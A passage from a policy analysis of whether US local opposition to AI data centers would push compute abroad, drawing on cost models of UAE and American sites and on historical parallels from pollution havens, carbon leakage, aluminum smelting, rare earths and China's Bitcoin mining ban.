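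Those two buildings were well advanced when the war began, but a company that decides to move now would get a later one, and the later phases are changing. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times citing six people familiar with the matter, the UAE is revising its plan for the whole 5 GW campus. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the new plan as a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites. Because redesign takes time and hardening costs money, something between the two war scenarios seems a better guide for new projects than the peacetime lead.

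### How well the model fits projects that meet opposition

The timeline in the Carnegie model starts at project approval, when the developer has all its major permits and has settled where the power will come from. Local opposition mostly affects projects before that point, so the model's 24 months does not include time lost to a county's refusal, a moratorium or a freeze on state air permits. Where opposition is strong, the American timeline is longer than the model's, and the UAE, whose officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, has a bigger advantage than 3.5 percent.

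But a refusal in one place need not delay the developer much. An industry operator told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that companies seek permits at several sites in parallel, often through specialized firms that sell ready sites to the hyperscalers, and that power is usually a tighter bottleneck than permits. The relevant delay is the time until the next-best American site can open. If a county adopts a one-year moratorium, a developer that waits loses $543 million. A developer with another site that can open three months after the original date loses $178 million, and the UAE would offer it almost no advantage after a short war.

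Whether such sites exist depends on electricity as well as politics. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) projects data centers' electricity demand in 2030 as a share of each region's generating capacity. The share is around a quarter or more in Oregon and Virginia, a level at which the grid may need dedicated new lines, and below a tenth in Texas. Texas has the electricity, but Abbott's permit freeze kept some developers from using it. The state government's decisions there therefore matter more to whether a delayed project is worth moving abroad than hundreds of county votes do.

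The same figures show how much a developer can afford to offer residents. A community deal that avoids a year's delay is worth up to $543 million to the owner of a 100-megawatt site, and one that avoids even three months is worth $178 million. Few counties have asked for anything close to that. But if a state ends its tax breaks for data centers, as Hinojosa proposed in Texas, a developer there loses about as much as it would from a six-month delay, even if the site opens on time.

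The model compares two new sites, but a stalled project has often used up part of its 24 months. If an American site is a year from opening and a new site in the UAE would need 22 months after approval, the American site would have to slip by more than ten months before the UAE site could open first. To move, the developer would also have to write off much of what it had spent on construction. Chips are easier to move because they usually arrive near the end of construction, and the owner can send them to whichever site has power, if the US government allows it. Opposition is therefore more likely to influence where a company puts its next data center than to make it move one that is half built.

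The two-month gap between the UAE's and the United States' timelines is within the margin of error. Phillips-Robins and colleagues based the American figure on 20 large projects in Epoch AI's database, which took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 on the grid. They raised these averages to 18 and 30 months because connection queues have grown and the database may favor unusually fast projects. The adjustment was reasonable, but without it the American average would be 19 months, three months faster than the UAE's, and the extra five months would be worth most of the UAE's lead.

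The UAE figure depends heavily on one project, Stargate UAE. Khazna, the developer of the Abu Dhabi campus, is also building a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman, the same size as the one in the model, and that project has gone worse. Epoch AI found that by November 2025, before the war, it was running more than a year late, and Nagraj reported in December 2026 that it was about to be delivered. A delay that long more than cancels the UAE's entire peacetime advantage.

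**Revenue.** In the model, revenue is the same in every country. This is a strong assumption, because a 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a site's value. If a site in the UAE earned 2 percent less than one in Texas, its lead would disappear. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared actual cloud prices, most of the ten countries fell within a 10 percent band, which is wide enough for price differences to change the ranking.

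AI data centers first reached 100 megawatts in mid-2024, and by March 2026 the largest cluster that Epoch AI tracked had about 1 GW. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say their analysis carries over to that scale because most costs rise in proportion to capacity. On that basis, a year's delay at a 1 GW site would cost over $5 billion. But a gigawatt of power is much harder to find than 100 megawatts, and the UAE could take only a limited number of projects. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full 5 GW campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. SemiAnalysis put the capacity delayed by local restrictions in the United States at 2.3 GW in October. Epoch AI's median forecast, made before the war, was that Stargate UAE would reach 1 GW in January 2028, so the UAE could not have absorbed all the delayed capacity by then,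 even if every developer had wanted to move.

**Finance.** The hyperscaler in the model pays for the site from its own profits, which many builders cannot do. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* argues that recent projects are too large for even the richest companies to fund alone, and that Gulf investors have much cheaper capital. For a cloud startup with weak credit, a Gulf partner's money may matter more than any difference in speed.

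### Why another study finds much larger savings

*Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) seems to make the case for building abroad far stronger. It examines what would happen if the world put new data centers where energy is plentiful and sent the computing work there by fiber-optic cable. The team, engineers at two universities in Hong Kong and Tianjin, estimated construction costs in more than 4,000 regions and combined them with maps of power lines, gas pipelines and cables in 149 countries. They then used a computer to search for the cheapest way to meet the demand for data centers in 2030.

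If developers stay near today's hubs and expand the local energy supply, 10 to 15 percent of the world's capacity still faces connection delays in 2030. Moving the work brings more than 95 percent of that capacity online. It also cuts construction costs by 44 to 47 percent and energy costs by 17 to 20 percent. In the scenario where AI grows slowly, construction costs fall from $17.70 to $9.60 per watt. That would save $810 million on a 100-megawatt site, more than a one-year delay costs in the Carnegie model.

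Much of the gap between the two studies arises because Qu and colleagues leave out chips and servers, which make up 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost in the breakdowns that Phillips-Robins and colleagues use. Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE works out to $38 per watt, including chips. If about $27 of that is for chips and other computing equipment, adding it to both costs in the comparison reduces the saving from 46 percent to about 18 percent.

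Other cost studies also reach different conclusions depending on whether they include the chips. McKinsey excluded chips when it compared the costs of 100-megawatt AI data centers in five countries, and found that electricity was the largest source of the differences. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* included the hardware and found that construction and hardware explained nearly all of the cost gap between China and the US, while electricity hardly mattered.

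Qu and colleagues also compare building abroad with an expensive domestic option. Their $17.70 figure is for a data center that generates its own power in a congested area, and it includes the land for the generators. American developers more often burn gas for a year or two until the grid connection arrives. In the Carnegie model, doubling the cost of the turbines lowers the site's value by $168 million, which implies that the turbines cost roughly $1.70 per watt. Part of the saving from moving abroad comes from access to spare grid capacity, which a developer can sometimes find in another state.

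Finally, Qu and colleagues minimized the cost to the whole world, which no single company does. Their total includes construction, operation and electricity but not revenue or taxes, and they say they did not explicitly account for energy security or data security. The 44 to 47 percent is best read as an estimate of what a well-coordinated world could save on buildings and power equipment. It is a poor guide to what a particular developer would gain by leaving Virginia.

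The paper is more useful on where the capacity would go. The United States is the largest source, with 45 to 47 percent of the capacity that moves. In the slow-growth scenario, Canada takes 47 percent, and Norway, Sweden and Finland together take another 27 percent. Canada and Finland also rank high in the Carnegie model, which uses quite different methods. In the fast-growth scenario, good sites run short, Canada's share falls to 29 percent, and much of the capacity leaving Europe goes to the Middle East. So the faster AI grows, the less likely well-governed neighbors are to have room for all the capacity that the United States and Europe turn away.

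### Which work can move

Training can take place far from a model's users, and so can any inference that nobody is waiting for. This includes batch inference, such as summarizing a million documents overnight, and the inference that developers run for their own research. The largest training runs are still hard to place because they need so much power at one site or a few closely linked ones.

For work with a user waiting, the limit is latency, the time a request takes to travel to the data center and back. Qu and colleagues allow up to 100 milliseconds. They assume 5 milliseconds of processing and, once detours in the cables are included, 0.012 milliseconds of travel for each kilometer of distance:

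**delay in milliseconds = 5 + 0.012 × distance in kilometers**

If the maximum acceptable delay is 100 milliseconds, a data center can be up to about 7,900 kilometers from its users. A data center in Norway could then serve New York, about 5,900 kilometers away. One in Abu Dhabi could serve London but not New York, which is about 11,000 kilometers away and would have a delay of 137 milliseconds. OpenAI claimed a shorter range for Stargate UAE, saying the site could serve users within 2,000 miles (about 3,200 kilometers), an area with roughly half the world's population, according to Informa Connect.

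Even 137 milliseconds of latency hardly matters for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that latency is not a significant factor in most uses of AI today, but they expect it to become more important with self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation. Qu and colleagues assume that 5 percent of computing must stay close to its users, that 25 percent of the work on AI servers can go anywhere in the world, and that the rest can move within the 100-millisecond limit. Their results do not depend much on these shares, and cutting the limit to 50 milliseconds leaves only about 3 percent more of the delayed capacity with nowhere to move.

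McKinsey gives more weight to distance and says that inference data centers need to be close to major users and within dense fiber networks. It cites continued investment in London, Singapore and Northern Virginia despite their high costs. That is evidence that customers and networks attract data centers, but it does not show that inference would fail elsewhere. McKinsey also studied sites that rent space to many customers, who may care more about location than a developer running its own models.

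Data laws are a firmer constraint. Many countries have privacy and data sovereignty rules that require some work to be done within their borders. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a data center in the Gulf does not satisfy such rules elsewhere. The rules also lead American companies to build abroad for foreign customers. Copyright law may also make it difficult to train frontier models in some countries.

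The need for operating staff does little to limit where a data center can be built. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a broad study of the industry, cites Meta's figure of about 100 permanent jobs at a large data center, and the researchers who use the chips can work from another continent. Construction depends more on local labor because it needs many electrical engineers, construction managers and other skilled workers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the war to make these workers harder to recruit in the Gulf.

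Developing new frontier models is therefore among the easiest work to move, and Brookings considers the risks of theft and sabotage greatest for this work. But a company that runs short of compute at home can keep developing its models there. It can serve its European and Asian users from abroad, or run its batch jobs there, and use the freed American chips for training. If a training campus in Texas is blocked, the company could then build a data center in Finland or Abu Dhabi without training frontier models in it.

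## What happened when heavy industry faced restrictions at home

Financial models can show what a developer would gain by moving abroad, but not whether developers actually move, and widespread resistance to AI data centers is too recent to show this either. But makers of metals, paper, chemicals and cement have faced tighter rules and more expensive power in rich countries since the 1970s, and economists have spent decades measuring how much of their production went abroad.

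### The pollution haven effect

When a country tightens its pollution rules, its factories pay more to comply, and some production shifts to countries with laxer rules. Economists call this the pollution haven effect. The pollution haven hypothesis makes the much stronger claim that lax rules determine where dirty industry goes, so freer trade concentrates it in the countries that regulate least. In *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, Taylor treats the hypothesis as a chain of steps that each need evidence. The warning about compute moving abroad also depends on such a chain.

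The pollution haven effect can exist even if the pollution haven hypothesis is false. Suppose a polluting industry needs a lot of capital, which is abundant in rich countries. Stricter rules may push a few factories out of a rich country, while most stay because access to capital matters more to them than the cost of compliance.

Early studies found little sign of either. Many compared industries at a single point in time to see whether the United States imported more of the goods that were costly to make cleanly. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, showed why this method misleads. They studied about 130 American manufacturing industries and their trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986, when the average industry's spending on pollution control roughly doubled as a share of the value it added. A simple comparison suggests that the United States bought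 relatively clean goods from Mexico, where the rules were presumably lax, and dirty goods from Canada. The likely reason is Mexico's cheap labor, which suits fairly clean industries, and Canada's natural resources, which suit dirty ones, with regulation playing little part.

To remove such differences, Levinson and Taylor estimated this equation:

**net imports = a × pollution control cost + b × tariff + industry effect + year effect + error**

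Net imports are imports minus exports, as a share of the American industry's shipments. The industry effect accounts for traits of an industry that stay the same over the period, such as its need for timber or cheap labor. The number *a* therefore measures whether net imports rose fastest in the industries whose pollution control costs rose fastest, and they did.

Another bias remained because each industry in the data combines narrower ones. When rules tighten, the dirtiest of these may close or move abroad, leaving the cleaner ones. The industry's average cost then falls as its imports rise, which hides the rules' effect on imports. To correct for this, Levinson and Taylor used only the part of each industry's cost increase that they could predict from conditions in the states where it was located, such as incomes and pollution from other industries. The correction raised *a* from 0.064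 to 0.144 for Mexico and from 0.53 to 0.79 for Canada.

For the average industry, higher pollution control costs added $14 million a year to net imports from Mexico and $79 million to those from Canada, about a tenth of the growth in trade over the period. The effect was probably larger in the 20 industries whose costs rose most. Even the uncorrected estimates imply that higher costs explain about a quarter of those industries' trade growth with Mexico and half of it with Canada, though Levinson and Taylor caution against applying an average effect to extreme cases. The corrected estimates failed one standard statistical test, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

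Most of the extra imports, measured in dollars, came from Canada, a rich democracy with its own environmental rules. Canada already sold the United States about seven times as much as Mexico did, and the displaced production seems to have followed existing trade patterns.

Studies have found little support for the stronger hypothesis. In a separate 2009 study, Levinson found that American manufacturing output grew by 24 percent between 1987 and 2001, while its air pollution fell by about 25 percent. If only output had changed, pollution would have risen by 24 percent, a difference of about 49 percentage points from what happened. A shift toward cleaner industries accounts for 13 of those points, and imports for only about 4. Most of the improvement came from cleaner production within each industry. Other economists have found much the same in Canada and Europe.

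Some companies responded strongly to environmental rules. Cherniwchan and Najjar (2020) found that stricter Canadian air-quality standards cut the average affected exporter's export revenue by about 20 percent. Hanna (2010) found that the US Clean Air Act led American multinationals to move some production abroad.

### Which industries could leave

Economists call an industry footloose if it can relocate easily. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, asked whether earlier studies had missed the pollution haven effect by averaging footloose industries with others that could hardly move. Across 382 narrowly defined American industries from 1978 to 1992, a 20 percent rise in environmental costs went with a rise of less than 1 percent in net imports, too small to distinguish from zero.

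They then measured three obstacles to moving: the cost of shipping the product, the value of an industry's buildings relative to its annual sales, and the advantage of being close to similar firms. The table shows what happened when an industry's environmental costs rose by one percentage point as a share of its spending on materials.

| Industry | Rise in net imports |
| --- | --- |
| Hard to move on all three measures | 0.2 percentage points |
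| Typical | 0.96 percentage points |
| Easy to move on all three measures | 1.5 percentage points |

The article describes these changes as decreases, but its regression results imply increases. The value of the buildings was the most important obstacle, and the only one that stayed statistically significant when the model included all three.

The most polluting industries tended to be the least mobile. Cement, for example, needs expensive plants and costs a lot to ship. Strict rules therefore fell most heavily on industries that could hardly leave, which helps explain why so many earlier studies found no effect.

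Ederington and colleagues also found that higher environmental costs raised net imports from developing countries but not from other rich countries, which is hard to reconcile with Levinson and Taylor's result for Canada. When Ederington and colleagues grouped trading partners by environmental standards instead of wealth, the effect for countries with low standards was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The two studies leave it unclear whether displaced production tends to move to places with weak rules.

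### Carbon leakage in Europe

The European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, requires power plants, steelworks and other large emitters to hand in an allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide they release. Economists warned that production would leave. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed research on such systems around the world. In 25 modeling studies, the average predicted leakage rate was 27 percent, with estimates from −8 to 90 percent. (The rate is negative if emissions also fall abroad, for instance because cleaner technology spreads.)

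Studies of what happened afterward found much less. Chen and colleagues combined 13 estimates of the effect on international trade and found nothing statistically significant. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, studied companies that already have plants in several countries, where leakage should be easiest. They compared the regional emissions of 1,122 multinationals, 261 of which had plants in the European system. The data, which cover 2007–2014 according to their 2021 working paper, show no shift of emissions out of Europe, even to countries with lax climate policies.

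For much of that time, however, allowances were cheap and governments gave many away. According to the European Commission, free allowances still covered nearly half of the emissions of power plants and factories in the system in 2024. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues conclude only that modest differences in carbon prices do not cause leakage. A ban on building is far harsher, and these studies are little guide to how industry would respond to one.

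Investment responded more than trade did. Chen and colleagues found a clear effect on investment in the four studies that measured it, some of which counted foreign subsidiaries instead of emissions. Even China's regional pilot carbon-pricing schemes, which charged only about $5 a ton on average, drove investment to other Chinese regions and abroad.

In *Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?*, Koch and Basse Mama (2019) compared regulated German multinationals with similar unregulated ones. They found almost no average effect on investment outside the EU, although the estimate was imprecise. Among firms that could relocate more easily, investment outside the EU rose by 52 percent, give or take 47. These firms were not in the energy-intensive industries that most worried policymakers. Koch told Clean Energy Wire that energy-intensive companies responded especially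 little because their plants cost so much to replace.

Investing abroad doesn't always reduce investment at home. *Multinational corporations and the EU emissions trading system* found that the system increased regulated firms' fixed assets in Europe by 11.1 percent. The increase was only 1.3 percent for one subgroup of multinationals, so a few companies may have expanded elsewhere.

American electricity is the closest parallel to computing over a network. California and a group of northeastern states cap carbon emissions from power plants, but their utilities can buy electricity from neighboring states over existing lines. Chen and colleagues cite one model in which leakage from California's scheme was 45 percent. In the observed data, the combined estimate for all generation outside the capped states is positive but not statistically significant, while the increase for coal plants alone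 is small but statistically significant. Production of something delivered by wire can evidently move more easily than cement production, though in this case it moved mainly to other American states.

Leakage also depends on how many places adopt the restriction. In the models, covering another 10 percent of world emissions lowers the leakage rate by almost 5 percentage points. If opposition to data centers spreads among rich countries, as it has begun to in Asia, fewer places will be able to take the projects that the United States turns away.

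### How aluminum smelting left Japan and declined in the United States

Smelters make aluminum by passing an electric current through alumina, a refined ore, dissolved in molten salt. *Aluminum Industry* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1990), written for the US Congress, puts the electricity needed at 6 to 8 kilowatt-hours per pound of metal. The American price of aluminum ranged from 47 to 76 cents a pound between 1980 and 1987. At 7 kilowatt-hours per pound, a smelter paying 5 cents per kilowatt-hour spent 35 cents a pound on power, or about half to three-quarters of that price, compared with 7 cents for a smelter paying 1 cent per kilowatt-hour.

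Japan had high power costs but wanted to make basic materials at home. At one point before the oil crises, it planned enough new aluminum smelters to more than double its capacity, according to Resources' *Aluminum*. The industry relied on tariffs, a cheap yen and cheap oil. Resources' *Restructuring the Aluminum Industry*, an essay by the economist Merton Peck, argues that tariff cuts and a stronger yen had already made the industry uncompetitive before oil prices jumped in 1973 and 1979. Higher oil prices then raised electricity prices much more in Japan than in countries with hydropower or cheap coal.

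Japan had aluminum smelting capacity of about 1.6 million metric tons a year in the late 1970s. By 1983, companies had closed more than half of the capacity that existed in 1975, and by the late 1980s only one small smelter was left, with a capacity of about 35,000 tons a year. The government helped by spreading the losses among shareholders, banks and taxpayers. New smelters were built mainly in Australia, Brazil and Canada, where power was cheaper, and Japanese companies kept part of the business by building some of them.

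Japanese investors did not always keep control of the smelters they built abroad. One of these was Inalum, a large smelter in Indonesia. In October 2012, AlCircle reported that the Indonesian government had refused to let them keep running it after their agreement expired in 2013.

Western Europe faced the same oil shocks but closed few smelters, because governments subsidized them or arranged cheaper electricity. Peck considers this support wasteful, but it shows that governments can keep an industry at home if they are willing to pay. The cheap power did not last. When energy prices soared again in the early 2020s, European producers idled over 900,000 tons of capacity in less than a year, according to Fastmarkets' *Why history provides a cautionary tale for aluminium*.

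The American decline was slower. Ten smelters closed in the 1980s, and capacity fell by 20 percent between 1980 and 1988, to about 4 million tons. American output of recycled aluminum rose over the decade by about as much as smelter output fell, so not all of the lost production moved abroad. But most of the growth in smelting was in other countries, and the American share of output outside the communist countries dropped from about 37 to 29 percent. At least one American producer, Alumax, sold shares in its domestic plants to raise money for expansion in Canada.

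All ten smelters that closed were in the South. Smelters in the Pacific Northwest, many of which dated from the Second World War and ran on cheap hydropower, survived longer. In 2000, the country still had 23 smelters, which made almost 3.7 million tons, according to Plunkert's *Aluminum*. Energy costs in the Northwest rose sharply that year, several smelters cut back, and many never recovered. By 2024, American smelters made only about 0.7 million tons. Canada had become the main foreign supplier, the Gulf states had built large smelters that run on natural gas, and China made more than half of the world's aluminum.

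Smelting a million tons of aluminum a year takes about 1.8 GW of continuous power, at 7 kilowatt-hours per pound. The United States therefore lost about 1.8 GW of smelting between 1980 and 1988, less than the 2.3 GW of data centers that local restrictions were delaying in October 2026. Japan lost about 2.8 GW in roughly ten years.

While demand for aluminum was growing, production shifted mainly because companies built new smelters in cheaper places. Closures became important only after 1980, when demand stopped growing. Demand for AI compute is still growing, so new data centers also affect where compute is located more than closures do.

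### Rare earths and dependence on China

The aluminum industry spread to several countries, most of them friendly to the United States and Japan, while rare-earth processing ended up almost entirely in China. The rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors and missiles. Their ores are not especially scarce, but the metals are hard to separate from one another. Separation takes a long series of chemical baths and leaves toxic waste that often contains radioactive thorium.

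From the 1960s to the 1980s, the Mountain Pass mine in California was the world's main source of rare earths. In the 1990s, a pipeline carrying its wastewater leaked repeatedly. Chemical processing stopped in 1998, and the mine closed in 2002. By 2010, China mined about 97 percent of the world's rare earths and did almost all of the separation. That year it cut its export quotas by about 40 percent, and shipments to Japan stopped during a territorial dispute. In April 2025, China began to require export licenses for seven rare earths and magnets made with them, and some American and European car plants paused production for lack of parts.

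The timing suggests that Chinese industrial policy mattered more than American environmental rules in moving the rare-earth industry to China. China began giving rare-earth exporters tax rebates in 1985 and restricted foreign companies' role in mining and separation from 1990. Its output overtook America's around then, years before processing stopped at Mountain Pass. Weak enforcement of China's own environmental rules also kept costs down, so regulation played a part in both countries.

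The later history of Mountain Pass supports this reading, since permission to operate was not enough to keep its new owner in business. The company obtained permits, invested heavily in a modern plant and restarted production in 2012, but rare-earth prices fell and it went bankrupt in 2015. Magnet production, which creates much less waste, also went to China. Investors with Chinese backing bought Magnequench, General Motors' former magnet business, in 1995, and its American production later ended.

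Some efforts to reduce the dependence placed processing in third countries. Lynas, an Australian company with Japanese financing, mines rare earths in Australia and opened a separation plant in Malaysia in 2012. Malaysians protested over the plant's radioactive waste, so building it outside Australia did not avoid local opposition.

Moving AI compute abroad would not necessarily create the same kind of dependence. China's power over rare earths comes from its near-monopoly on processing, whereas about three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. An American company with a data center in Abu Dhabi would also keep its chip designers and AI researchers, while the American rare-earth industry lost much of its expertise along with its plants. But compute is more vulnerable in one way, because companies can't stockpile computing time as they can rare-earth magnets, so a host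 that cuts off a data center causes a shortage immediately.

### How AI compute compares

The table compares aluminum smelting with AI data centers on the main things that made heavy industry move or stay.

| | Aluminum smelting | AI data centers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | Half or more of the metal's price where power was expensive | Less than 5 percent of revenue in the Carnegie model |
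| Sunk capital | Kept many old smelters open | Ties down buildings and power equipment, but not chips |
| Transporting the output | Cheap by ship | Almost free |
| Trade barriers | Few on the metal in the 1980s | Few on the output, but export licenses for chips |
| Restriction at home | Lasting rise in power prices | Usually a delay, sometimes a ban |

**Electricity.** Expensive electricity gives a data center much less reason to leave than it gives a smelter. In the Carnegie model, doubling the price of electricity lowers the value of a data center site by only about 4 percent. The same increase would leave a smelter that spends half its revenue on power with nothing for ore, wages or anything else. Data centers can therefore outbid smelters for electricity and take over the power that departing smelters used. Alcoa's old smelter site in Rockdale, Texas, for example, later housed one of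 the country's largest Bitcoin mines.

**Sunk capital.** Data centers are not obviously easy to relocate by the measure that mattered most to Ederington and colleagues, the value of an industry's buildings relative to its annual sales. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE suggests that a 100-megawatt site has roughly $1.1 billion of buildings and power equipment, about half of its first full year's revenue in the Carnegie model. The average industry in the American data had buildings worth only about a quarter of its annual sales. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the American figure leaves out equipment.

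**Transport.** Data centers can ship their output more easily than any heavy industry can. Cement makers stay near their customers because cement is heavy and cheap, while a data center can send a model's answers and weights across an ocean for almost nothing. The leakage of electricity generation between American states may therefore be a better guide to compute than the history of cement or steel, although an undersea cable reaches far more countries than a state's power lines do.

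Tariffs protected domestic heavy industry by taxing competing imports. Europe is now doing something similar by charging for the carbon emitted in making some imports, and Chen and colleagues found that measures of this kind cut modeled carbon leakage by about 9 percentage points. The output of an AI model doesn't pass through customs, so a tariff on it would be hard to collect. The United States has more control over the chips, which have to cross a border before a foreign data center can open.

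Most of the pollution studies measured small, lasting cost increases, averaging about 1 percent of a company's spending on materials or of the value it added. By contrast, a one-year delay causes a one-time loss of more than 5 percent of a data center's value. The studies measured nothing comparable to a lasting ban.

If the 2.3 GW of delayed American data centers leaked at 27 percent, the average rate in the carbon models, about 0.6 GW would be built abroad. This rough estimate is probably too high for now, because most of those data centers will open late rather than be lost, and because observed carbon leakage has usually been lower than the models predicted. But compute could leak more than carbon has, because its output costs almost nothing to transmit and the industry is choosing sites for tens of gigawatts of new capacity.

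The history of aluminum smelting in the United States and Japan suggests that AI compute is most likely to move abroad when developers have no good alternative at home. American companies closed their southern smelters, but those in the Northwest, where power was cheap, kept running for another decade or more. Japan had no such region and lost almost its whole industry within about ten years. A moratorium in one state leaves AI developers roughly where American smelters were in the 1980s, able to build elsewhere in the country, while a lasting national ban would leave them without a domestic alternative, as Japan's smelters were.

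## Where computing went after restrictions in China, Singapore, Ireland and the United States

In May 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, an industry that relied on cheap electricity, and miners lost every legal site in their largest market at once. Singapore and Ireland imposed milder restrictions, which limited new data centers but left existing ones running. Because these cases involve computing, they are better evidence about AI than smelters are, though none closely matches the American backlash.

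### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin has no central bank to record transactions, so miners around the world compete to do it. They run warehouses full of specialized computers that try to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and the winner records the latest transactions and earns new bitcoins. The hashrate, or number of guesses per second, measures their computing power.

*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) gives the University of Cambridge's estimates of each country's share of the world's hashrate just before and after the ban. *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) extends them to January 2022. The 2026 figures, from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), were produced by Luxor, a mining company, so comparisons with the earlier years are rough.

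| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% | 12% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% | about 2% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% | 17% |

Bitcoin mining appears to have moved very quickly. The world's hashrate fell by 38 percent in June 2021, had almost fully recovered by late December, and reached a record in February 2022. American hashrate rose 2.7-fold between June 2021 and January 2022.

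Some of bitcoin mining's shift away from China would have happened anyway. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that China's share of mining had already dropped from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, before the ban. The American share quadrupled over the same period.

Many Chinese miners also never left. China's reported share of global hashrate was zero in July and August, then jumped to 22 percent in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that anyone could have rebuilt so much hidden capacity in a month. It thinks many miners kept running through the summer and disguised their location with foreign proxy servers. If so, some of the apparent growth in mining abroad that summer was mining in China. Ireland and Germany, for example, showed sizable shares, although the Centre knew of no significant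 mining in either country.

Electricity use is harder to disguise. George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, compared China's four main mining provinces with its other provinces, and five American mining states with other states, before and after the ban. Monthly consumption fell by 1,692 gigawatt-hours in each Chinese mining province and rose by 419 in each American mining state:

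**leakage = (5 × 419) ÷ (4 × 1,692) = 31 percent**

That is close to the 27 percent average in the carbon models. George and colleagues found a smaller fall in China when they estimated the effect in each country separately, and those figures imply leakage of 44 percent. Neither calculation includes mining that moved to Kazakhstan or Russia, although the study found no significant rise in electricity use in mining countries other than the United States.

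Leakage of 31 or 44 percent is compatible with the near-complete recovery in hashrate, because new machines make more guesses per unit of electricity and some old ones were still running in China. Bitcoin pays out roughly the same total reward however many machines compete for it, so each machine that stopped in China raised the earnings of all the others and gave miners elsewhere a reason to expand.

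Customs records support the idea that equipment moved. After the ban, American imports of mining machines rose 58 percent relative to imports of similar electronics. The machines went mainly to states with established mining operations, such as Texas and Georgia. The miners mostly followed existing patterns, as did the displaced factories that Levinson and Taylor studied. Most of the displaced mining that George and colleagues could trace went to a rich democracy.

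Kazakhstan was the main exception, but its boom was brief. Its hashrate peaked in October 2021. Repeated power outages and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners to stop temporarily. The government also raised their taxes and began to crack down on unregistered operations. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan had dropped out of the top ten.

AI computing would probably move abroad less than Bitcoin mining did, at least in the short run. Many mining farms are housed in containers that trucks can carry. In 2020, Sichuan's share of China's mining rose from 15 to 61 percent as miners moved south for cheap hydropower in the rainy season. AI data centers have elaborate cooling systems and fiber connections, and George and colleagues judge them less mobile than mining farms but more mobile than traditional heavy industry. China also shut down machines that were already running, whereas American moratoriums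 mostly affect projects that have not opened.

### Singapore's pause and the boom in Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when existing ones were using 7 percent of its electricity, according to Fortune (2025). It lifted the pause in January 2022. The Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, had almost no data centers in 2020.

| Date | Johor | All of Malaysia |
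| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Almost none | |
| 2024 | 397 MW | 505 MW |
| 2025 | | 860–1,025 MW |
| Mid-2026 | About 875 MW | |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | | 2,100 MW |

The figures up to 2024 come from *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, an economic monitoring body for East and Southeast Asia. The rest come from AMRO and the property consultancy JLL, whose forecast for 2026 appears in TechNave's *Malaysia to double its data centre capacity by the end of 2026*. JLL does not directly give the Johor figure for mid-2026, which is inferred from an estimate that the state's plans, including projects under construction, would bring its capacity to 7,000 MW, eight times the current level.

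*Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, calls Johor the "overwhelming" beneficiary of Singapore's pause, with $35 billion of investment. Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba invested there. The Chinese companies' use of Malaysian data centers is relevant to export controls.

However, most of Johor's growth came after Singapore had lifted the pause. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had also set off a worldwide rush for computing power. An executive at PDG, which has data centers in both places, told The Edge Singapore that the pause and the sudden growth of AI both drove the company's rapid construction in Johor. According to AMRO, Malaysia's other attractions included low electricity prices, ample water, tax incentives, few natural disasters and a reputation for neutrality between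 the United States and China.

Singapore continued to restrict new data centers after its formal pause ended. Its approvals since 2022 have come with sustainability requirements that AMRO thinks suit small operators better than hyperscalers. In 2026 the government provisionally awarded 200 MW of new capacity, far less than companies had asked for. Fitch, a credit-rating agency, expects much of the unmet demand to go to Johor, according to BusinessToday's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

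Singapore's restrictions therefore probably redirected a lot of investment, but most of the 7,000 MW planned in Johor should not count as leakage. Singapore is a crowded city-state that imports power and water, and it could hardly have accommodated that much capacity. Much of it would serve new demand that required cheap land and electricity somewhere in the region.

Johor is also unusually close to Singapore, so a data center there can serve Singapore's users and use its undersea cables and engineers. For a company refused permission in Singapore, building in Johor is more like moving across the state line from Memphis than moving from Virginia to Abu Dhabi. The case is evidence that companies cross a border when the other side offers nearly everything they had at home, but it is weaker evidence about longer moves.

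### Dublin's halt to grid connections

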